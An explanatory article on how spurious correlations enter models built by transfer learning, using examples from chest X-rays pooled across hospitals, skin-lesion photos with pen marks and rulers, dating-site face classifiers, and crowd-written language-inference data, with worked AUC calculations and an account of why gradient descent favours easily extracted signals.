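# Spurious correlations in transfer learning: how irrelevant signals enter a retrained model, persist in use, and can be found

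## What transfer learning is and what makes a correlation spurious

Transfer learning builds a machine learning model for one task by starting from a model already trained for another. Developers use it mostly when they have few labelled examples of the new task. A spurious correlation is a link in a dataset between the right answer and an irrelevant property, and it exists only because of how people gathered the data. A model retrained on a small dataset can score well by relying on such a link, but it then makes mistakes wherever the link does not hold.

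Suppose developers want a program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. They have 4,000 X-rays, each labeled positive or negative according to the patient's final diagnosis. The program will be a neural network, which computes its answer from an image using several million adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs a batch of images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. Four thousand images are few for setting several million weights from a random start.

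More images would be hard to get. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) attribute the scarcity of labelled medical data largely to the cost of expert annotation and laboratory tests. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) still list this scarcity among the field's main obstacles.

To build a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays, the developers download a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. This earlier training is called pretraining, and it produces the pretrained model, also called the source or base model. The model consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a last layer, which turns the embedding into a score for each class. Because the ImageNet classes don't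 apply to X-rays, the developers replace the last layer with one that has a single output for pneumonia, then continue training on the X-rays. This further training is called fine-tuning. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a paper on dental X-rays, explains that fine-tuning can work because the early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, which X-rays also have. ImageNet weights are still the usual starting point for work on dental X-rays.

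### How much of the network changes

Fixed-feature transfer freezes the encoder and trains only the new last layer, while full-network fine-tuning can change every weight. *From Adults to Children* (Inácio, Proença and Neves, 2026) tried both on eight pretrained networks with 11,894 adult chest X-rays. One of them, DenseNet-121, has 6.95 million weights and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. With five labels, fixed-feature transfer trains only the last layer's five times 1,024 weights and five offsets, about 5,100 values in all. Full-network fine-tuning trains all 6.95 million weights, though for this network the researchers set the encoder's learning rate, which governs the size of each step, to a tenth of the last layer's.

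With large language models, full-network fine-tuning becomes expensive, because every new task leaves behind another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a way round this. The weights of a layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Only A and B change during training. If W₀ is 12,288 by 12,288, it holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B with r = 4 together hold 98,304. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. Afterwards the developers can add BA into W₀, and the resulting model runs at the original speed. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000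 and matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning. Unlike fixed-feature transfer, LoRA alters the inner layers, so the embedding can change too.

How much transfer learning helps depends on how much data the developers have. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets. Fine-tuning a pretrained network beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset, and it came close to its best accuracy about 17 times faster. With only 47 to 800 examples in total, training just the last layer matched or beat fine-tuning the whole network. The advantage of pretraining shrank as the data grew, and training from scratch caught up at 1,600 images on a set of aircraft photographs.

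The gain from pretraining is less dependable for X-rays, which look little like photographs. *CheXtransfer* (2021) reports that ImageNet pretraining improved chest X-ray performance for 12 of 16 network designs and did nothing for the other four. In *Transfusion* (2019), frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random ones on retinal images, but the gap was far smaller on chest X-rays. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) showed that a pretrained model can also carry its own spurious signals into the new task.

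### Signals, confounders and shortcuts

Suppose the 4,000 X-rays came from two hospitals. The developers asked hospital A for pneumonia cases and hospital B for routine check-ups, and neither delivery was pure: 1,900 of A's 2,000 images are positive, and 100 of B's 2,000. A's scanner also happens to leave a slightly darker border around the picture. The clouding that pneumonia produces in the lungs is the task signal, the property that the developers mean the model to use. The dark border is a spurious signal. It predicts the label in these data, and only because of how the developers collected them. As a diagram, with each arrow running from cause to effect:

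dark border ← choice of hospital → pneumonia label → clouded lungs

The label stands in for the disease. Neither the border nor the disease causes the other, and darkening the border of a healthy patient's X-ray would not make the patient ill. The two are correlated because the choice of hospital affects both the image's appearance and the share of positive labels. That makes the choice of hospital a confounder, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) defines as a variable that affects both the input and the outcome. The term is used loosely, however, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to the artefact itself, such as a watermark. The older sense, a common cause, is more useful for tracing where a signal came from.

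Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, turn a diagram of this kind into a condition that a dataset either meets or fails. They split the image into features that the disease causes, x_Z, and features that come from a patient attribute such as sex or race, x_A. With y for the label, the data are unbiased if, for every combination,

p(y | x_Z, x_A) = p(y | x_Z)

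This condition means that the disease features already contain all the information in the image about the label. The 4,000 X-rays badly violate it when the hospital replaces the patient attribute. If the lungs in an X-ray are so ambiguous that a positive label is as likely as a negative one, a dark border raises the probability of a positive label to 95%, and a light border lowers it to 5%.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats an attribute as spuriously correlated if its presence changes the probability of some label, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). Clouded lungs and dark borders both satisfy this inequality, so someone still has to judge which attributes are irrelevant. The paper adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the spuriously correlated attributes. When a model relies on a spurious signal, its decision rule is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues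 (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

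The problem is often called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small, involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious whenever it is not causal, which is too broad for this purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied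 on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data; in 104, it was that the correlation is irrelevant to the task. Defining a spurious signal by how the data were collected fits the most common complaint, because there is no reason to expect a link that depends on one round of data collection to hold in the next.

### Noise, leakage and weak predictors

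Random noise produces correlations too. In a dataset of ten images, a property that is present or absent at random, with equal odds, has one chance in 1,024 of matching all ten labels, so among a thousand such properties, about one should match perfectly. A model that relies on it has overfitted. New images from the same hospitals expose this error because the coincidence does not recur, but they would not expose reliance on the dark border, which appears in every new image from hospital A.

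Label leakage means that the training data contain information about the answer that won't be available when the model is in use, such as the word "pneumonia" stamped on an image after the diagnosis. Unlike the stamp, the border will still appear in the images the model receives in practice, but its relation to the disease will be different. Splitting a patient's X-rays between the training and test data is also leakage, and it inflates the test score.

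A weak predictor can still be genuine. Faint clouding might correctly indicate pneumonia only 60% of the time, but it does so at hospital A, hospital B and elsewhere, because the disease produces it. We therefore can't judge whether a correlation is spurious by its strength. In the 4,000 X-rays, the border agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the appearance of the lungs may well agree with it less often.

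### Internal tests, external tests and AUC

Before training, developers set aside some of their images for testing. A test on these images is internal, because they come from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses images from other sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study across three hospital systems. The distinction is very important when a model relies on a shortcut.

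Two imaginary classifiers are tested on sets of 1,000 images, half of them positive for pneumonia. The first uses only the image border and predicts pneumonia whenever it is dark. The second uses only the lungs and is right on 850 images at any hospital. On an internal test, the first is right on 950 images. At an outside hospital where sick and healthy patients are equally likely to have dark borders, it is right on 500. On a test set that reverses the original link, so that dark borders go with healthy patients 95% of the time, it is right on 50.

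| Test set | Border-only classifier | Lungs-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: border agrees with label in 95% of cases | 95% | 85% |
| Border and label independent | 50% | 85% |
| The 95% agreement reversed | 5% | 85% |

Developers who looked only at the internal test would keep the wrong classifier. Training also favors that classifier. Suppose a network can read both signals and that, given the label, they err independently. The odds that the border is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and for the lungs they are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. When the two disagree, the border is right more than three times as often as the lungs. The most accurate rule on these data therefore always follows the border, and the lungs add nothing to its accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, which implies that relying on a spurious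 feature can improve performance on data from the same distribution.

Researchers often reverse the link between a cue and the label to test whether a model relies on the cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes text classifiers trained on two sets of examples in which an inserted cue predicts the label to different degrees, then tested on a set where the relation is inverted. Few real hospitals would produce a complete reversal, but it makes the score easy to interpret. If the cue were merely independent of the label, a model that used only the cue would score 50%, the same as a model that had learned nothing. With the link reversed, a score far below 50% points to reliance on the cue, and can roughly indicate how strong that reliance is. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape alone gave about 85% accuracy,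 and colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases. The trained classifier scored 14% when the colours were reversed. Using colour alone would have given 2%, so the classifier evidently still made some use of shape.

Medical studies often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, alongside accuracy or in place of it. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC has an advantage over accuracy when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. However, a model that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUC. On the internal test, the border-only classifier ranks 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of pairs correctly and ties on another 9.5%, so its AUC is 0.95.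 The same calculation gives 0.5 when border and label are independent and 0.05 when the link is reversed.

A drop in performance on an external test can suggest, but does not prove, that a model uses a shortcut. The networks that Inácio and colleagues trained on adults reached an AUC of about 0.92 on other adults and about 0.78 on children, averaged over the five labels. Children differ from adults in anatomy and in how often they have each disease, so even a model that uses no shortcut could perform worse on them. Castro and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients (population shift), in how common the disease is (prevalence shift) and in the scanner or protocol (acquisition shift). An external test can involve all three at once. To isolate a shortcut, researchers have to change only the suspected signal in the image.

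## How data collection ties an irrelevant signal to the label

Links like the one between the dark border and pneumonia arise in real datasets without anyone intending them. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, and doctors draw on the skin next to a mole that worries them. People choose photographs of themselves to suit an audience. Workers paid to write example sentences tend to repeat the same patterns.

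### Pooling hospitals with different rates of disease

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

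Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana patient was an outpatient. But Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than the NIH and Indiana labels. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive whenever the report raised pneumonia as a possibility. A network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai's images would therefore be learning partly about a labelling convention.

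The researchers took a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They held back all the Indiana images as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
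| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, far above its score on any other test set. But at each hospital separately, it was only about as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones as a network trained there alone. The gain came from pairs in which the sick patient was at one hospital and the healthy patient at the other. Going by the counts for the full dataset, these make up about three-quarters of all pairs, and the network must have ranked roughly 98% of them correctly to reach 0.931 overall.

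Pooling did not obviously hurt performance elsewhere, since the pooled network's 0.815 in Indiana was the best of the three, although Indiana had only 39 positive images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. But its 0.931 on the mixed test set gave a false idea of how well it would work at each site. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled network correctly cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed test set, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai alone, 23.4% at NIH alone and 23.0% in Indiana. A buyer who relied on the mixed test would expect false alarms for about three in ten patients without pneumonia, when the rate at NIH and in Indiana was nearly eight in ten.

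This can happen only if the image reveals the hospital, and it does. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One visible clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

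### How much the hospital alone is worth

Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and calls every Mount Sinai patient positive and every NIH patient negative. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of sick patients whom the rule calls positive, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom it calls positive. Now draw one sick and one healthy patient at random. The rule ranks them correctly if the sick one is at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). It ties if both are at the same hospital, which has probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR), and a tie counts half. Adding the first expression to half the second, most terms cancel:

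AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (TPR − FPR)

Mount Sinai had 14,515 positive images and NIH had 1,353, so TPR = 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915. Mount Sinai had 27,881 negative images and NIH had 110,767, so FPR = 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201. The AUC is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran the equivalent check on the test images alone and got 0.861. On the mixed test set, a rule that uses only the image's hospital performs better than the network trained on NIH images and about as well as the one trained on Mount Sinai images.

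The hospital rule can score well even if the network doesn't use it, so the researchers tested whether it does by drawing five new cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but its division between the hospitals changed. In the most extreme cohorts, one hospital had a prevalence of 9.9% and the other 0.1%. The first hospital then has 990 of the 1,000 sick patients and 9,010 of the 19,000 healthy ones, so the hospital rule has a TPR of 0.99, an FPR of 0.474 and an AUC of about 0.76. When prevalence is 5% at both hospitals, TPR equals FPR and the rule's AUC is exactly 0.5. The middle column of the table gives the rule's AUC for each cohort, calculated with the same formula, and the last two columns give the results for the trained networks.

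| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule (calculated) | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the higher the networks scored on the internal test, regardless of which hospital had the sick patients. Their scores in Indiana did not improve. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the label, because the researchers varied only where the sick patients came from. The evidence that this shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. Scores there fell from 0.732 to as low as 0.641, but the confidence intervals are about 0.17 wide and overlap heavily.

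The problem can persist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only later. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but by the formula above, a rule based on the department would have an AUC of only about 0.51. A signal that a network can detect perfectly may therefore be nearly useless as a shortcut if the base rates are close. By contrast, in the early COVID-19 datasets that took each class from a different source, the source alone predicts the label perfectly, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

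### Marks that clinicians leave

Dermatologists often photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. Before a biopsy, they may mark the spot with a violet surgical pen. Ink in the photograph therefore indicates that an expert found the mole suspicious, and a network can learn to rely on the ink instead of the mole's appearance.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and that European regulators had already approved as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without pen marks, then cropped the marks out. The network mistook 17 of the benign moles for melanoma in the unmarked pictures, 58 in the marked pictures, and 3 in the cropped ones. It missed one melanoma in the unmarked pictures and none in the others.

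The lesions were the same each time, so the ink is by far the most likely cause of the 41 extra false alarms. Cropping must have done more than remove ink, since the cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones. Perhaps other things near the edge of the picture also misled the network, or the tighter framing helped. The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, but this is a conjecture.

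Most of this failure would have been hard to see from AUC alone. Adding ink lowered the AUC only from 0.969 to 0.922, because it raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike and mostly preserved their ranking. But a clinic has to choose a threshold, and at the network's threshold the share of benign moles correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that concern them with a ruler. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that the Stanford group's network, which had started from ImageNet weights, was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler. In their data, pictures with rulers more often showed cancer.

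A network can learn an irrelevant signal that is only weakly correlated with the label. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive that many researchers use to fine-tune skin cancer models. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports, from a very rough count, that some sort of measure appears in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. A classifier that used only the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.13 − 0.05) = 0.54, barely better than guessing, yet both networks in the study learned to use it. The ruler can still help reduce training error because it matters in borderline cases. It multiplies the odds of cancer by 13/5, or 2.6, so a lesion that otherwise looks as likely to be benign as malignant becomes 72% likely to be malignant.

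These artefacts remain in the data that people use now. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found rulers in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in the 2019 ISIC dataset, ink in 621 and darkened corners in 9,187. These totals don't show how each artefact is linked to the diagnosis, but the group has published a mask showing where each artefact lies, so other researchers can now count the artefacts separately for melanomas and benign moles.

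Another way to gauge the problem is to remove the lesion. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) destroyed all the clinically meaningful information in the images and found that a network could still learn to classify them much better than chance. Covering the lesion with a box, which also hid its outline, lowered performance further. As a check, the researchers trained and tested the network on blank images. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, attributes the remaining performance in such experiments to rulers, ink, hair and the borders of the frame. Its own attribution maps, made on the public HAM10000 dataset, repeatedly highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. These maps are weaker evidence, because the mapping method responds strongly to any sharp edge, whether or not the diagnosis depends on it.

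More recent models have the same weakness, but less predictably. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. They asked it whether skin lesions were malignant and searched its internal activity for visual concepts that affected the answer. Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were named "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", but the images that best matched them showed blue and purple pen marks. Drawing such marks on generated pictures of skin also raised the probability. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt, the effect disappeared for light skin but persisted for dark skin. Whether this model uses the ink therefore depends on the prompt and the patient's skin tone, and a test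 with one prompt could miss it.

Treatment also leaves visible signs in images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that these tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled positive for the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and then miss emergency patients who have not yet been treated. This shortcut is harder to catch than the one in the pooled hospital data because doctors everywhere use chest tubes. A network that relies on it could pass external tests at many hospitals and still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis.

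### Photographs that people choose of themselves

The irrelevant signal can come from the people in the dataset, as well as from an institution or a clinician as in the medical examples. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, used 35,326 photographs from a US dating site and labelled each person's orientation by the gender of the partners they were looking for. In a setup close to fixed-feature transfer, they ran the faces through VGG-Face, a network pretrained to recognise individuals, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting embeddings.

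Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier correctly identified which man was gay 81% of the time. For women, its accuracy was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2018) replied in an essay, *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, that the classifier might be detecting how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. For pairs of women, they tested a rule that guessed the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. The rule was right for 63% of pairs. This percentage is an AUC, and by the formula for the hospital rule, it requires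 a gap of only 26 percentage points between the two groups in wearing eyeshadow. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things such as lipstick, hair length and glasses, raised the AUC to 70%, about what the network had achieved from one photograph.

The essay also suggested that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and a camera held high does the opposite. If straight men more often photograph themselves from below, a network could be detecting the camera angle rather than a real difference in jaw shape.

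Wang and Kosinski had already listed grooming among the features their classifier used, so the disagreement was over whether it used anything else. Their main defence was that the encoder had been trained to recognise the same person across many photographs. Such a network has to disregard lighting, expression and the angle of the head, so its embeddings should contain little about them. But it has no reason to discard glasses, which can help to recognise a person because someone who wears them in one photograph usually wears them in the next. Wang and Kosinski also tested the classifier on Facebook photographs of gay men, which it could tell from the straight men's dating photographs 74% of the time. Finally, they argued that the danger to privacy is the same whether a program detects orientation from bones or from eyeshadow, which is right but does not show what the classifier learned.

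In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites and a similar network, which scored 68% for men and 77% for women. His models gave much the same answers when the subjects changed their make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position, and he found no correlation between head position and sexual orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation. But a model trained on faces so blurred that little remained beyond brightness and broad colour still scored 63% and 72%, and face shape seems unlikely to account for most of that. Leuner left open how much of the signal came from the face itself and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

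A better experiment controls how the photographs are taken. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang did this in 2024 for political orientation. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory under standard conditions, with neutral expressions and controls on how the subjects presented themselves. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, a face-recognition algorithm's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the subjects' political views. Some signal therefore remained, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The result does not carry over directly to sexual orientation, and dating-site photographs are especially unsuitable for testing whether faces carry a similar signal for that trait, because people choose them to attract a particular audience.

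### Habits of the people who write the examples

Text datasets often contain sentences that people wrote specifically for them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photograph's caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The workers produced about 570,000 pairs.

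In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, and always giving the most common answer scores 34%, but the classifier scored 67%. It scored about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources.

The workers had found quick ways to do a tedious job. To write a false sentence, they often negated something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write one that might be true, they added a detail that the caption didn't mention, such as a reason for what someone was doing. The label itself caused these words to appear, through the instruction the worker was following,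 so no hospital or other outside factor had to connect them.

The researchers then removed every test example that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. Three of the leading models of the time, which were also given the premise, scored around 85% on the full SNLI test set but around 70% on the remaining examples. This drop slightly exaggerates the artefacts' effect, since examples without a giveaway may also be harder for other reasons, but it suggests that a good part of the models' scores depended on the workers' habits.

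Those models predate large pretrained language models, but pretraining did not eliminate the problem. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. In that dataset, when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. They counted 2,158 examples that fit this pattern and 261 that broke it. They then wrote test sentences in which the pattern fails. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains every word of "the judge slept" but does not imply it. BERT, which had scored 84% on MultiNLI, got most such cases wrong.

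Replacing the crowd workers with language models seems to make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had GPT-4 and two open models write new hypotheses for part of SNLI, following similar instructions. BERT models that they fine-tuned on these hypotheses alone predicted the labels with 86% to 96% accuracy. A language model's fixed writing habits are easier to recognise than the varied habits of thousands of people. Text that developers curate to give a language model a certain manner or behaviour can contain similar regularities, which the model learns to produce as well as detect.

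### Collection choices that break each link

The direct remedy for pooled hospitals is to make the share of positive labels the same at each one, as in the cohort with 5% prevalence at both hospitals. This can waste a lot of data. To bring Mount Sinai down to the NIH rate while keeping all its negative images, the developers would have to discard about 14,200 of its 14,515 positive ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, doubt that the approach can work across many institutions, where there may be too few images to discard any and the prevalence may not be known in advance.

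It is better to collect both classes in the same place and at the same time. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two COVID-19 models in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. The first was trained on a public compilation of images in which contrast and sharpness differed between the classes. Its AUC was 1.00 on the internal test and about 0.6 at three outside sources. The second was trained on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals over the same eight months. Its internal AUC was lower, at 0.78, but close to its AUC on outside data, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.79.

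Taking images of both classes from the same region does not ensure that they differ only in the disease. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) used COVID-19 and ordinary pneumonia images from one Spanish regional health system, and the same team prepared both sets. The AUC still fell from 0.96 on familiar sources to 0.63 on new ones. The pneumonia images were taken before the pandemic, so the two classes differed in date and perhaps in equipment.

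A clinic can photograph a skin lesion before marking it with a pen, and can put a ruler beside every lesion or beside none. Likewise, the useful X-ray for chest tubes is the one taken before treatment. Developers can crop existing pictures, which worked well in the experiment on pen marks but discards the surrounding skin.

Researchers can also restrict the dataset to patients about whom doctors had already made the same decision. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, trained a network, without pretraining, to tell melanomas that had invaded deeper tissue from those that had not. They kept pictures with pen marks in the data. Every lesion required removal, so the ink could not separate lesions that worried a dermatologist from those that did not. They acknowledged that doctors might, in theory,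 outline thick melanomas more often, but thought this unlikely. The resulting model has a narrower use, because a network trained only on melanomas cannot screen moles.

A researcher who takes standard photographs of faces removes most of the signals people add by choosing their own pictures, but this doesn't control for who volunteers. If the gay and straight volunteers come through different channels and differ in age or occupation, those differences will show in their faces, so the researcher has to recruit both groups in the same way or match them afterwards.

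For text, researchers can arrange the examples so that the same wording appears equally often under each label. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this for a task in which a model chooses which of two assumptions makes an argument work. BERT had scored 77%, three points below untrained people, partly because the right assumption contained "not" more often than the wrong one. The researchers added a copy of each argument with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became the right one. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone could not reveal the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

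## What fine-tuning learns, keeps and overwrites

In the imaginary set of 4,000 X-rays, the dark border agrees with the label more often than the lungs do, so it makes statistical sense for a network trained on them to rely on the border. But networks also rely on spurious signals that predict the label less well than the task signal does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a signal's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

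In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on pictures that each contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape gave evidence about the label, and the researchers varied the shapes' relative size separately from how predictive their colours were. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. When the circle was four times the square's size, the network relied on it too heavily even if its colour was the less predictive of the two.

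Photographs gave a similar result. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, the model must classify a bird pictured against land or water as a waterbird or a landbird. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for a statistically ideal classifier. Accuracy rose again when the researchers removed the background's colour or enlarged the bird, and networks that started from ImageNet weights behaved the same way.

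### Why the easy signal comes first

Part of the explanation lies in how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, updates the weights. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. For one example with inputs x and label y, which is 1 or 0, the gradient of the usual training loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) x

Here w·x is the score, and σ converts it into a probability. Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights. Each weight's update therefore depends on how wrong the model is and how large that weight's input is.

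Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a case in which a model relies on the less reliable of two signals because its values are larger. The first input is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The second is +1 or −1 and always matches. If all weights start at zero, the model is off by 0.5 on every example. The average push on the first weight is 0.5 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4, and on the second it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The score multiplies each weight by its input, so after one small step the first signal contributes 80 times as much as the second. They added 298 inputs of pure noise and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the first input matched the label only 10% of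 the time.

In fixed-feature transfer, the last layer's inputs are the numbers in the embedding. How much it relies on a signal therefore depends on how strongly the pretrained encoder represents that signal. The encoder may strongly represent a signal that a person would hardly notice, such as a site signature.

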